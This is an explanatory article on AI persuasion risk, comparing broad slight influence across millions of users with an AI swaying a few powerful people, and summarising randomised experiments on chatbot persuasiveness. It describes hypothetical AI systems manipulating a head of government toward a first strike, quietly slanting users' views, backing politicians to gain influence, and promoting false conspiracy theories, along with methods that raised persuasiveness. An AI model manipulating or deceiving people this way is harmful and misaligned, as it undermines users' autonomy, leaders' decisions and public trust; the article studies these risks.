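# AI persuasion risk: mass exposure versus superhuman persuasion of key people

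## What the two routes are and where the dispute began

AI persuasion means changing people's beliefs, attitudes or actions through what an AI system writes, says or shows them. Most research on it concerns chatbots that run on large language models, which learn from vast amounts of text to produce fluent replies. Hundreds of millions of people talk to such chatbots every week, sometimes about politics (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*). Researchers, AI developers and commentators have warned that AI persuasion could do serious damage. Some fear that it will slightly influence a great many people, while others fear that an AI system could become persuasive enough to do the damage by swaying a few powerful people.

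### Persuasion, manipulation and deception

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, defines persuasion broadly as any influence that aims to change what a person believes or does. Rational persuasion uses facts, reasons and evidence, is open about its aims, and succeeds only if the case survives the listener's own scrutiny. Manipulation bypasses that scrutiny, for instance by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting information. Deception is manipulation in which the persuader deliberately causes a false belief. Coercion is a separate category because it restricts a person's options by force. These definitions build on *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed and colleagues, 2024), which allows that a single act can mix rational and manipulative elements.

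The line between honest and manipulative persuasion is hard to draw. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) objects to defining manipulation as influence that bypasses reason, because such definitions miss some real cases and include innocent ones. For example, we often believe what other people tell us without conscious reasoning, but ordinary testimony is hardly manipulation. Relying on a rule of thumb can also be rational.

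Intent is harder to deal with, because it is unclear whether a language model has any. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024), a review of work on AI deception, describes one approach that avoids the problem, which is to count any output as deceptive if it is false or leads people to false beliefs, whatever the system intends. The review warns that this gives up some useful analytical tools. Burtell and Woodside (2023), in *Artificial Influence*, do the same for persuasion, which they define as a process by which AI systems alter the beliefs of their users, whether or not anybody wanted that result. One of their examples is Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who came to believe that the company's language model LaMDA was sentient after long conversations with it in 2022, though Google had no wish to convince him of that. The broad definition is more useful for a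 question about harm to society, since an unintended slant can change opinion as much as a deliberate one.

### Two routes to harm

The mass route is harm from many AI conversations or messages, whose total influence grows with the number of people reached. Suppose one company's assistant has 500 million regular users, and its training accidentally gave it a slight bias toward one side of a dispute, such as how strictly governments should regulate AI companies. It states no falsehoods, and no single answer reads like propaganda. Over a year, the average user's view shifts by a point or two toward that side. Nobody would notice so small a change in a friend, but it could decide a close referendum. Because every user gets the same slant, the errors do not cancel out as they might among people who read different newspapers.

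In October 2025, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told the economist Tyler Cowen that he feared AI models might take over the world by accident (*Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence*, Conversations with Tyler, 2025). He said a tenth of the world was using ChatGPT each week. In the scenario he described, everyone talks to one model, the model keeps learning from everyone, and "it just subtly convinces you of something" without any intention. Cowen was less worried, saying that as a professor he finds people pretty hard to persuade.

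The key-person route is harm from persuading one or a few people with unusual power, and it doesn't require broad adoption. For example, suppose a head of government in a border crisis uses an AI system as a private adviser. The generals advise patience, but over several nights the system argues that the enemy will attack within hours, that the generals are covering for their own failures, and that only a first strike can save the country. The leader orders the strike, which could happen even if no one else used the system.

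Besides heads of government, possible targets include the leaders of AI companies. *slightly super persuasion will do*, an essay on the discussion forum LessWrong, singles them out, noting that their models write code that runs almost everywhere and their chat services reach close to a billion people. The essay also describes a scenario in which an AI backs many ambitious politicians and concentrates on those who make progress. It includes a friend's objection that the market for power is mostly efficient and that people, unlike a computer under attack, adapt and push back when they see something strange happening.

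### How experiments put a number on persuasion

The usual experiment is simple in outline. Hackenburg and colleagues asked participants to rate their agreement with a UK policy stance on a scale from 0 to 100. Software then assigned each participant at random to a text conversation with an AI or with a human persuader, while a control group chatted with ChatGPT-4o about a neutral, non-political subject. The persuasive conversations had a median length of six turns and 14 minutes. Afterwards everybody rated the same stance again. The persuasive effect is the difference between the groups:

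persuasive effect = average agreement after persuasion − average agreement after the control conversation

Random assignment makes the groups alike on average at the start. The control conversation accounts for changes unrelated to persuasion, since people seldom give exactly the same rating twice. If agreement rises from 40 to 55 among people who talked with a persuader and from 40 to 42 in the control group, the persuasive effect is 15 minus 2, or 13 points. The published analyses also adjust for each person's starting attitude, which makes the estimate more precise. The AI systems in these experiments had an effect of roughly 13 points.

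The same chatbot could score quite differently depending on what the control group does. Akbulut and colleagues had their control group read information cards selected to favour one side, so their comparison measures what a chatbot conversation adds to slanted reading material. Using a neutral chat as the control would measure the whole effect of hearing the case. Akbulut and colleagues also gave participants tasks with something at stake, including a commitment of money, because participants risk nothing when they pick a number on a scale.

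An average shift of 10 points does not mean that 10% of people changed sides. Suppose 100 people rate their support from 0 to 100, and anyone above 50 counts as a supporter. The average rises by 10 points if everyone moves from 30 to 40, which adds no supporters, or if everyone moves from 45 to 55, which makes all 100 people supporters. It also rises by 10 if ten people move from 0 to 100 and the other ninety don't move, and the two figures match only in this unusual case.

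Real data show the same gap. Hackenburg and colleagues found an average effect of about 13 points. They also found that 48% of the people who opposed a stance before talking to an AI supported it afterwards, compared with 24–34% of those who talked to the various groups of human persuaders. The 48% sounds much more dramatic than the 13 points, but it is a raw share, so it includes some people who started just below the midpoint and would have crossed it on a second rating whatever they had talked about in between.

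Their donation experiment also separates the two quantities. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Those who talked to the AI gave on average 14.7 pence more than those who talked to professional fundraisers. The share of people who gave anything was only 6.0 percentage points higher, so much of the extra money came from larger gifts.

The average effect is close to the right measure for the mass route, at least as a starting point, because elections and markets combine the decisions of many people. It is much less useful for the key-person route. A 13-point average is compatible with a particular minister not moving at all or reversing course completely. The experiment can't show which would happen, because each participant has only one conversation about a stance and nobody observes what that person would have thought without it.

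### Two senses of "superhuman"

People who argue about superhuman persuasion often have different abilities in mind. In the weak sense, an AI is superhuman if it moves people further on average than the best human persuaders under the same conditions. In the strong sense, it is superhuman if it can reliably get a chosen, unwilling person to do something that requires a sacrifice.

In typed conversation, AI has achieved superhuman persuasion in the weak sense. The systems that Hackenburg and colleagues tested outdid professional canvassers and elite competitive debaters, including four world champions. These results do not show that AI is superhuman in the strong sense. The participants had volunteered for a paid study, they lost nothing by agreeing, and in the donation experiment they could give up at most a pound. A general asked to disobey orders would risk a career and perhaps a life,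 and would hear colleagues argue the other way. In AI as Normal Technology, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at persuading people to act against their own self-interest. That kind of persuasion is much closer to the strong sense than to the weak one.

*Risks from AI persuasion* (Barnes, 2021) proposed a test for an intermediate ability, which it calls "highly competent persuasion". A person is told that they are about to talk to an AI avatar that can fake images and video and may be lying. They can then talk to it for as long as they like. The AI passes if, about half the time, the person comes away trusting it above other sources of information for at least the next few days. This is harder than shifting a rating because the person is on guard. It falls short of the strong sense because the AI only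 has to succeed about half the time, and only has to win trust rather than get the person to do something costly. It could still be a step toward the strong sense, since someone who keeps returning to one adviser gives that adviser many more chances to persuade them.

### The early statements, 2020 to 2023

Daniel Kokotajlo, who later became known for his AI forecasts, gave an early statement of the worry in *Persuasion Tools* (2020). He expected the technology to improve slowly and defences to improve with it, so that society's ability to reason together would deteriorate, but not massively. He thought even this mattered, because a society that reasons worse is worse at noticing and solving every other problem, including dangerous AI. His main mechanism, in which ideologies use the tools to keep their followers and win new ones, belongs to the mass route. But his list of possible tools also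 included a "coach", which studies one target and advises a human on how to win that target over. The most extreme tool he listed was an input that simply makes its target comply, which he presumed would work on AI systems but not on people.

In an essay the following year, Barnes estimated the odds that persuasive AI would become technically possible, with about $100 million of dedicated effort, at least a year before AI could plan strategically over long periods. Barnes gave highly competent persuasion a 15% chance and two milder forms 30% each. One was a companion with as much influence over someone's opinions as a charismatic and opinionated partner, and the other was an assistant that people trust more than their friends on questions they cannot check. Barnes called the numbers "very made-up".

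The reasoning behind them has lasted better than the numbers. Barnes argued that evolution should have left people fairly resistant to manipulation by strangers, and that political campaigns relying on brief contact seem to achieve little. Persuaders have always lacked personal time with each target, and AI supplies that in bulk. On this view, the mass route does not need superhuman skill, because ordinary skill and months of daily contact might be enough. Barnes used two examples as a lower bound for what a stronger persuader could do to one person. The first was the most charismatic humans, given plenty of time and information about the target. The second was "AI box" experiments, role-playing games in which one player acts as a confined AI and tries to talk the other into releasing it.

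In 2023, Burtell and Woodside noted that companion chatbots already had large followings. They argued that AI might persuade better than people do because it can draft many replies and pick the most promising, never tires, and costs little per conversation. But it has no body or first-hand experience to make it credible, and many people distrust new technology. Speed and scale worried them most. Ideas normally spread from person to person, but an AI system could present one to millions directly, perhaps faster than political institutions can respond. They warned that what most people believe could eventually depend on the few who run the systems.

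The phrase "superhuman persuasion" reached a much wider public on 25 October 2023, when Altman wrote on social media that he expected AI to be capable of it "well before it is superhuman at general intelligence". The post, which the University of Birmingham's *Super-persuasive AI* reproduces, had 3.7 million views. It mentioned "very strange outcomes" but gave no details. Lee (2023), in *ChatGPT chief warns of some 'superhuman' skills AI could develop*, collected reactions for Fox News. One commentator dismissed the idea of a hidden message that turns people into zombies and expected something more like better-targeted advertising. Another saw nothing beyond what a rhetorically gifted human can do, and a third thought that some AI had already reached the superhuman level. Altman had not said which sense he meant. His forecast has come true on the weak reading, at least for typed conversation,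 but it remains a forecast on the strong one.

### Why the speed of adoption matters

The mass route is limited by how quickly people adopt the technology and whether they keep using it. Barnes expected companions and assistants to take several years to spread, and concluded that their effect on society would matter only if overall AI progress was fairly gradual. If AI went from useful to overwhelmingly powerful within months, other dangers would arrive first. Narayanan and Kapoor argue more broadly that AI's benefits and risks appear when people deploy it, not when a laboratory develops it, so its effects on society come slowly even if its abilities grow fast.

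Slow adoption may not limit the key-person route, because a newly trained system could do harm through one user long before the public had heard of it. But this route has other obstacles. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that accounts, identity checks and other security measures may keep an AI from reaching its target at all, and a head of government has more of these protections than most people, as well as staff who read messages first.

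Still, access is no obstacle when the powerful person starts the conversation. In the interview with Cowen, Altman said that he talks to ChatGPT mostly about his family and his work, and that he would be ashamed if OpenAI were not the first big company with an AI chief executive.

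## How harm scales with exposure, persuasive strength and number of targets

With mass exposure, small effects add up, so reaching twice as many people roughly doubles the influence. Whether an attempt to persuade key people succeeds depends on how likely each one is to give in and how many of them the persuader needs.

### A simple model of the mass route

A rough measure of mass influence is

total influence = people reached × average effect per person × retention

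The persuasive effect per person is measured in points, and retention is the share of that effect that remains on the date that matters, such as polling day. The total is in person-points, where one person-point is one person moved by one point.

A message that moves 50 million people by 1 point has an influence of 50 million person-points, while one that moves 1 million people by 5 points has an influence of 5 million. If both effects fade at the same rate, the first message has ten times the influence of the second. To match it, the second would have to reach 10 million people or move its audience by 50 points, which is almost four times the effect of the best AI persuaders in the experiments described above.

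How long persuasion lasts can matter just as much. When Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed their participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. A single conversation in spring might therefore have only about a seventh of its initial effect on a vote in autumn.

However, people who use an assistant all year are exposed repeatedly. Suppose each month's use adds 0.2 points, and 80% of the accumulated shift remains from one month to the next. The shift then climbs toward 0.2 ÷ (1 − 0.8) = 1 point and stays there while the person keeps using the assistant. This estimate may be too high, because it assumes that the tenth month of hearing an argument adds as much as the first.

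*The Paradox of Small Effects* (2023) uses similar reasoning about advertising. A single campaign ad barely changes anyone's views, but it is also a tiny part of the political communication a person encounters in a lifetime. Small effects per ad are therefore compatible with exposure and persuasion determining political attitudes almost entirely. People also influence their friends, which increases the total effect. The argument shows only that a large total effect is possible, and finding its actual size would require measurement.

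### Receiving a message and accepting it

It is hard to count how many people a message reaches, because a message can appear on someone's screen without their noticing it. To account for this, the political scientist John Zaller divided opinion change into two steps. A person first receives a message, by encountering and understanding it, and then accepts or rejects it. Zaller's full theory, the Receive-Accept-Sample model of 1992, adds that people answer survey questions using the considerations that come to mind most easily. Recent considerations come to mind more easily, so a rating given minutes after a conversation may exaggerate how much the person's view has changed.

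In Zaller's theory, people who pay more attention to politics receive more messages, but they are also better at noticing and rejecting those that conflict with their values. Suppose people with low, medium and high attention have a 20%, 60% and 90% chance of receiving such a message, and those who receive it have a 50%, 40% and 10% chance of accepting it. Multiplying the two gives overall chances of acceptance of 10%, 24% and 9%, so the middle group is the most likely to change its mind.

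The evidence is better for the reception step than for the acceptance step. In *The RAS Model*, Dobrzynska and Blais (2005) tested both on Canada's 1988 election, in which the main issue was a free trade agreement with the United States. Among the most politically aware third of voters, 65% knew where the parties stood on ties with the United States, compared with 30% of the least aware third. But contrary to the theory, the most aware voters were no better than others at matching their opinion of the agreement to their existing leanings. In *What Nature and Origins Leaves Out*, Zaller (2012) maintained that the core of the model still works, but conceded that his book had neglected opinions that political leaders cannot easily shape, such as hatred of taxes.

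In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) point out that researchers usually skip the reception step by putting participants in front of the AI's message and measuring only acceptance. Outside the laboratory, a campaign must first get voters to talk to its chatbot, which costs money and often fails.

An everyday assistant has less trouble with this, because its users start the conversation and want to read the answer. If Zaller is right about resistance, users should also resist a slant less when it has no party label, since they see nothing that obviously conflicts with their values. The Canadian results are a reason not to rely too heavily on that prediction. The advantage of having willing readers is also limited, because an assistant can only slant answers to questions people ask, and *Easy to Produce, Hard to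 Persuade* (2026) predicts that most people will go on consuming relatively little political news even if AI use becomes widespread.

A message's effect also depends on the messages opposing it. Zaller (1991), in *Information, Values, and Opinion*, modelled citizens who hear two competing streams of communication and whose opinions depend partly on which is more intense at the time. If two rival campaigns use equally persuasive chatbots and reach the same number of people, much of their influence should cancel out, unlike the influence of a slanted assistant that voters on both sides use.

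### Why exposure usually matters more than persuasiveness

Ben Tappin, a co-author of the Hackenburg study, argues in *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* (2025) that researchers have concentrated on persuasiveness when they should have concentrated on exposure. Both matter in principle, but exposure varies far more. Widely seen content often reaches tens or hundreds of times as many people as typical content, while hardly any message is tens of times as persuasive as the average one. A mediocre message with a huge audience will therefore usually have more influence than a brilliant one with an ordinary audience.

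Research on political advertising supports the claim about persuasiveness. *The small effects of political advertising are small*, by Coppock, Hill and Vavreck, reports small effects across 59 experiments, whatever the context, message, sender or audience. American campaigns' own ad tests also support it. According to the corrected figures in *Errata for How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters*, the standard deviation of the ads' true effects on vote choice was 1.4 points in 2018, and 0.5 and 0.3 points in two groups of 2020 races. That is about half the average effect, so an ad one standard deviation above average is roughly one and a half times as persuasive as the average ad.

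AI developers can improve on this, but not tenfold. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues found that post-training (further training of a finished model toward a goal such as persuasion) raised persuasiveness by up to 51%, and better prompts raised it by up to 27%. Even if the two gains multiplied, persuasiveness would not quite double, and a campaign could gain more by doubling its audience.

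Jennifer Allen, Duncan Watts and David Rand (2024) applied the same multiplication to vaccine content on Facebook. They estimated how much each link would reduce people's intention to get vaccinated and weighted that by how many people had viewed it. Links that fact-checkers had flagged as misinformation reduced intentions more per view. But unflagged sceptical links reduced intentions by 2.28 percentage points per Facebook user, compared with 0.05 points for flagged ones, according to CIDRAP, an infectious-disease news service at the University of Minnesota. The 46-fold gap came almost entirely from exposure. One widely viewed item was a Chicago Tribune article about a healthy doctor's death. The researchers estimated changes in intentions and did not count actual vaccinations.

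Tappin's conclusion generally holds for digital content, but it depends on exposure varying more than persuasiveness, which isn't the case when the audience is already fixed. If an assistant has 500 million users this year whatever its developer does, a new version that is twice as persuasive has twice the influence. Exposure and persuasive strength can also trade off. Hackenburg and colleagues note that their strongest effects came from sustained text conversations, which are hard to reproduce outside a paid survey, whereas millions of people will glance at a short post. Tappin's comparison also concerns total influence, so it is of little use for assessing a decision that rests with one person.

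### When a small shift changes the outcome

Total influence grows smoothly with exposure, but harm can occur suddenly, when that influence crosses a threshold. If 40 million people vote in a referendum and one side leads by 200,000 votes, just over 100,000 voters (about 0.25%) could reverse the result by switching sides, because each switch narrows the lead by two votes.

Suppose 40 million people vote in an election and one side leads by 200,000 votes. Opinions lie on a 100-point scale, and people vote according to which half they are on. A slanted assistant then moves every voter 1 point toward the losing side. If opinions are spread evenly, one voter in a hundred crosses the midpoint, so 400,000 people switch. Each switch changes the margin by two votes, so the losing side wins by 600,000. If opinions are polarised and only one voter in 500 is close enough to cross, 80,000 people switch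 and the original winner still wins by 40,000. If the lead had been 4 million votes, the slant would not have changed the winner in either case.

A one-point shift on a survey scale may change the vote by considerably less than a point. Zaller, discussing the political scientist Gabriel Lenz's research, writes that supporters who adopt their leaders' positions often "parrot the party line, but do not vote it".

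### The arithmetic of persuading key people

For the key-person route, let q be the probability that the persuader gets a chosen target to take a particular action. If the plan needs all of k people, and each yields with the same probability, its chance of success is

q^k

If any one of m people is enough, the chance is

1 − (1 − q)^m

The second formula works by calculating the chance that everybody refuses, which is (1 − q)^m, and subtracting it from 1.

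Suppose a persuader has a 5% chance of persuading each target (q = 0.05), independently of the others. It has about a 3 in 10 million chance of persuading every member of a group of five, but about a 64% chance of persuading at least one person in a group of twenty.

| Chance of persuading each target (q) | All five of five | At least one of twenty |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 in 10 billion | 18% |
| 5% | 3 in 10 million | 64% |
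| 20% | 1 in 3,125 | 98.8% |
| 50% | 3% | over 99.9% |
| 90% | 59% | over 99.9% |

Many arrangements lie between these extremes. If a committee of five decides by majority, a persuader with q = 0.05 has about a 1 in 860 chance of winning over three or more members, which is thousands of times higher than the chance of winning over all five. The right formula for a real decision depends on how the institution divides authority.

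The number of possible targets, m, also links mass exposure to the persuasion of key people. If hundreds of officials consult the same assistant, m is larger and the assistant is more likely to persuade at least one of them.

### When the targets are not independent

Both formulas assume independence, meaning that one target's response does not change the odds for the next. This assumption often fails. Suppose there is a 5% chance that an AI finds an argument that persuades everyone, and otherwise it persuades nobody. Each target still has a 5% chance of being persuaded, but the chance of persuading all five rises from 3 in 10 million to 5%, and the chance of persuading at least one of twenty falls from 64% to 5%. The responses of officials who share a source of information or trust the same adviser could be correlated in the same way, though less strongly.

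Targets can also warn each other. Suppose each approach has a 5% chance of success and a 10% chance of exposing the plot, which ends it. The chance of at least one success in up to twenty attempts is then about 32%, half of what the simple formula gives. This is one way to quantify the objection, which came up in the LessWrong essay, that people notice strange behaviour and push back.

Repeated attempts on the same person are even less independent than attempts on different people. A minister who has refused ten times is probably harder to persuade than the average minister, so the eleventh attempt is less likely to succeed than the first was.

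People also differ in how persuadable they are. Even if the average chance of persuading someone is 5%, this variation helps a persuader who needs only one person and can try many, and it hurts one who needs everybody. In the extreme case, one official in twenty is certain to yield and the other nineteen never will. A persuader who needs only one and can try all twenty is then certain to succeed, but a plan that needs all twenty will fail.

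### Why an average shift does not give the value of q

A persuasion experiment's average effect is not enough to determine q in these formulas. Suppose an action requires a shift of 50 points, and the average effect is 13 points. If nobody moves backwards, at most 26% of people can have moved that far, because 26% of 50 is 13. But everyone could also have moved by exactly 13 points, in which case nobody moved far enough to act. The average is therefore consistent with any q from 0 to 26%, and q could be higher if some people moved the other way.

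That range applies only to people like the participants, who had volunteered. Hackenburg and colleagues caution that people who would not opt into such conversations might respond differently, and someone trying to persuade a key person may need to sway just such a person. They also cite earlier work in which AI's effects on attitudes and on behaviour could be uncorrelated, so a large change in someone's rating doesn't necessarily make them more likely to act accordingly.

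The true q could also be higher than a short experiment suggests, because a persuader with one important target could spend months on that person.

Measuring q directly would require large trials that count how often a persuader gets a specified, unwilling person to do something that requires a sacrifice. If a persuader failed with all 60 targets in a trial, the result would still be compatible with a q of almost 5% at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, a persuader who needed to persuade only one of twenty people would succeed more often than not.

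## Randomised experiments on how far a chatbot moves opinion

In randomised experiments, a conversation of about ten minutes with a chatbot moves people's views on a policy by roughly 10 points out of 100. The figure varies with the topic, the model, its training and its instructions. These differences matter for both mass exposure and the persuasion of key people, because they show who could build a highly persuasive chatbot and what would make it more persuasive.

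### How far one conversation moves people

The first large experiments used single written messages. In *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2024) had 24 language models write 720 messages on ten American political issues and tested them on 25,982 people. Persuasiveness grew with the logarithm of a model's size, so each equal gain required multiplying the size by the same factor. The best models of the time were barely more persuasive than models a tenth as large. The larger models' advantage seemed to come from writing coherently and staying on topic, so extra size adds little once a model can do both.

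Conversations persuade more than messages. The levers study (Hackenburg and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) collected 76,977 responses from 42,357 adults in the UK. Most of them talked with one of 19 models, for nine minutes on average, while it argued for one of 707 policy stances. A 200-word message by OpenAI's GPT-4.5 moved people 6.9 points, and a conversation with the same model moved them 3.6 points more than the message did. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found no clear advantage for interaction over a generic message, but its experiments were much smaller and may have missed a difference of this size.

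Opinions about famous politicians are harder to shift. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) had a chatbot argue for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump with more than 2,300 Americans. Three rounds of messages moved support by 2–3 points out of 100. Vargiu and Nai (2025) note in *AI chatbots can persuade voters* that this is still more than the average political advertisement achieves. A similar experiment on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs shifted opinion by more than 10 points, probably because fewer people had firm views on the measure.

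In the published reviews of *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*, as the manuscript was then called, a referee asked how many people had changed sides. The changes in voting intentions are partial evidence. After the conversation, the share of participants who said they would vote for Harris rose by 2.1 percentage points in the pro-Harris group, and the share for Trump rose by 1.4 points in the pro-Trump group. In the experiment on Canada's 2025 election, the gains were about 5 points for Mark Carney and 7 for Pierre Poilievre. In the American experiment, supporters who talked to a chatbot that backed their own candidate also rated themselves roughly 2.5 points more likely to vote, so a campaign could gain from such conversations without changing anyone's choice of candidate.

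*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) provides the most direct comparison with ordinary campaigning, from two experiments with 19,145 participants and seven models. It measured the share of people who took the persuader's side, rather than points on a scale. On whether illegal immigrants should be eligible for in-state college tuition, chatbots raised support by 20.3 percentage points and a campaign video of 30 to 60 seconds by 13.5. On the minimum wage, the chatbots' effect was 13.6 points and the advertisement's was 5.9. The minimum wage comparison is weaker because a technical fault replaced the advertisement with a blank page, and the researchers had to adapt a figure from an earlier study.

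The chatbots in these experiments had more time to persuade people than the advertisements did. In the first experiment, the chatbot wrote a median of 614 words over seven turns, far more than anyone can say in a one-minute advertisement. The results therefore show what happens if a campaign gets a voter to sit through a conversation. An advertisement is also easier to outperform than the canvassers and champion debaters whom Hackenburg and colleagues recruited for their comparison with human experts.

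### Model size and post-training

The levers study randomly assigned the model, instructions and personal information used in each conversation, so its results separate the effects of several ways of making a chatbot more persuasive.

| Change to the chatbot | Extra effect (points) | Effect without the change (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times the computation in training | 1.6 | 10.6 |
| Choosing the best of several replies, open models | 2.3 | 7.3 |
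| Choosing the best of several replies, commercial models | 0.6 | 9.8 |
| Instruction to use facts and evidence | 2.3 | 8.3 |
| Information about the participant | 0.4 | 8.5 |

The figure for computation is a projection from the trend across all the models. The trend was clear among open models that the researchers had post-trained identically, but commercial models, which each company post-trains in its own way, showed no reliable trend. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o had an effect of 11.8 points, larger than that of GPT-4.5 (10.5) or xAI's Grok-3 (9.1), although outside estimates put both at several times its size.

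In a direct comparison, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, though the two were probably equally large. That gain is slightly more than the trend predicts from a hundredfold increase in computation. Companies keep their post-training methods secret, so nobody outside OpenAI can tell which change was responsible.

A routine update to a widely used assistant could therefore make it a third more persuasive, perhaps without the company intending it. However, the models in this experiment were following instructions to persuade. Such an update would do harm through mass exposure only if the assistant were also pushing a view.

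### Choosing the most persuasive reply

The researchers tried two kinds of post-training aimed at persuasion. The first, which trained models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from an earlier round, produced no detectable gain.

The second used a reward model, a copy of GPT-4o trained on 56,283 persuasive conversations to predict, from the exchange so far, how much a given reply would move the participant's opinion. At every turn, the chatbot drafted 12 or 20 replies, the reward model scored them, and the participant saw only the highest-scoring one.

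With this help, the effect of Llama 3.1 8B, an open model small enough to run on a laptop, rose from about 6 points to about 9. Hackenburg and colleagues report that this made it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. They conclude that people with modest resources could build highly persuasive models, since anyone can download an open model and remove its safeguards.

Although the small model wrote the replies, a reward model based on GPT-4o chose among them. The researchers had trained the reward model on tens of thousands of conversations with paid participants, whose opinions they measured before and after. The result shows that a small model's best drafts are as persuasive as a large model's usual ones, but someone with only a laptop would still lack the means to find those drafts. The method improved commercial models much less, possibly because their drafts were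 too similar for the selection to make much difference.

The method suits mass persuasion, where a campaign can collect thousands of reactions and reuse what it learns. It is much harder to apply to one head of government, because nobody has thousands of recorded conversations with that person. A persuader would have to assume that what works on survey participants also works on that leader.

### Why facts persuade

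Each chatbot in the levers study also received one of eight instructions about how to argue. The most effective instruction, to concentrate on facts and evidence, had an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Some well-known psychological techniques did worse than the plain instruction, including moral reframing, which presents a policy in terms of the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, which begins by drawing out the listener's views at length.

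The researchers attribute differences in persuasion to claim density, the number of checkable factual claims in a conversation. Under the facts instruction, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 otherwise. Across the eight instructions, each additional claim was associated with another 0.3 points of persuasion. Claim density accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasive effect across all conditions and 75% among commercial models.

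This is good evidence that facts matter, but it doesn't isolate their effect. The experiment randomised the instructions, not the claims, and an instruction to cite evidence may also make a chatbot sound more expert. Lin and colleagues came closer to a direct test by forbidding some chatbots to use facts. In Canada, the ban cut the gain for Poilievre from 7.2 percentage points to 2.5, but it made no significant difference to voting intentions for Carney, or for either main candidate in Poland.

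Chen and colleagues' study, which compared chatbots with campaign advertisements, is harder to reconcile with the explanation that facts persuade. They gave newer models the same instruction to use facts and found no benefit overall. It raised the effect of Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 17.4 to 20.3 percentage points but cut that of GPT-5 from 20.4 to 11.0. Opinions shifted more in conversations where the chatbot suggested a concrete action, such as calling a representative, but not in those where it cited sources and numbers. These are correlations, and a chatbot may be more likely to suggest action when the person is already being persuaded. The best instruction for one model can be a poor one for another, so a finding about GPT-4o may not apply to its successors.

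### Why accuracy fell as persuasion rose

An automated fact-check, which agreed well with professional fact-checkers, rated 81% of the chatbots' claims in the levers study as more accurate than not. But the changes that made chatbots more persuasive usually made them less accurate. The facts instruction lowered the accurate share of the March 2025 GPT-4o's claims from 78% to 62%. That version's accurate share was also about 12.5 percentage points lower than that of the less persuasive August 2024 version.

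The researchers then estimated the effect of the most persuasive combination of everything they had tested. It was 15.9 points on average, and 26.1 among people who were initially opposed. These chatbots made 22.5 claims per conversation, of which 30% were inaccurate, compared with 16% across the whole study.

A model told to produce dozens of facts may run out of ones it can state reliably. The evidence favours this explanation over the alternative, that false claims persuade better than true ones. Telling a large Llama model to make information up did not make it more persuasive. Conditions with more false claims were also no more persuasive than conditions with the same total number of claims but fewer false ones. The Llama test was weak, though, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points.

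False claims add more to a chatbot's persuasiveness when the conclusion it argues for is also false. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then had a chatbot argue for or against it. A version of GPT-4o without safeguards raised belief by 13.6 points when it argued for the theory and lowered it by 12.1 when it argued against. The standard version had similar effects in both directions, so its safeguards made little difference. When the standard version was told to use only accurate arguments, it still lowered belief by 11 points when arguing against a theory, but raised it by only 4.6 when arguing for one. In about 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to promote a theory, it did not, and often argued against the theory instead.

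This is consistent with the levers study, because the chatbots were arguing for different kinds of claims. Most policy questions have true facts on both sides, so a chatbot can argue either side without inventing anything. The conspiracy theories were nearly all false, which leaves a chatbot that sticks to the truth with much less material. An AI trying to convince a leader that an enemy will attack tonight, when no attack is coming, would also have few true facts to use. A rule against false statements would make its task harder but not impossible. Even in the most accurate quarter of the pro-conspiracy conversations in the first experiment, belief rose by 10.7 points, because a selection of true facts can still mislead.

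Developers can make a large difference here. In the last of the four experiments, Claude Opus 4.6, Grok 4 and Gemini 3 Pro raised belief in the theories by 16 to 23 points when told to promote them. GPT-5.2 mostly ignored the instruction and argued against the theories, and belief fell by 14 points.

Corrections also worked. In the first experiment, after a second conversation rebutted the chatbot's false claims, people believed the theory 5.8 points less than they had at the start. The correction came straight away and addressed the exact claims the person had just read. A leader's staff could do the same only if they knew what the AI had said.

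### Tailoring the argument to the person

Tailoring arguments to each person, a common fear about AI persuasion, added little to the chatbots' effect in the levers study. The researchers tried three methods. They gave some chatbots the participant's starting opinion and reasons for it, trained others on conversations that included such information along with age, politics and similar details, and gave the same information to some of the reward models. On average, personalisation added 0.4 points to an effect of 8.5, and no method added more than 1 point. Argyle and colleagues likewise found that tailored messages were not clearly better than a generic one.

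By contrast, Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024), in *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, found that people rated AI-written messages as more persuasive when the messages matched their political ideology, and were willing to donate slightly more to politicians who used them. But people can call a message persuasive because they already agree with it, so these ratings don't reliably show whether it changes minds.

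If tailoring adds only about 5%, a campaign loses little by sending everyone the same arguments. That makes mass persuasion cheaper and removes the need for personal data, so privacy laws would do little to prevent it.

The same result weakens the argument that an AI with a detailed profile of a leader could find arguments that work on that leader and few others. Personalisation can help only to the extent that different people respond to different arguments, and on policy questions they seem to respond much alike. But the chatbots in these experiments had only a participant's age and party to work with, and at most ten turns to use them. An AI adviser that has read a minister's messages for a year might have information about a private fear or an old grudge, and none of these experiments tested how much more persuasive that would make it.

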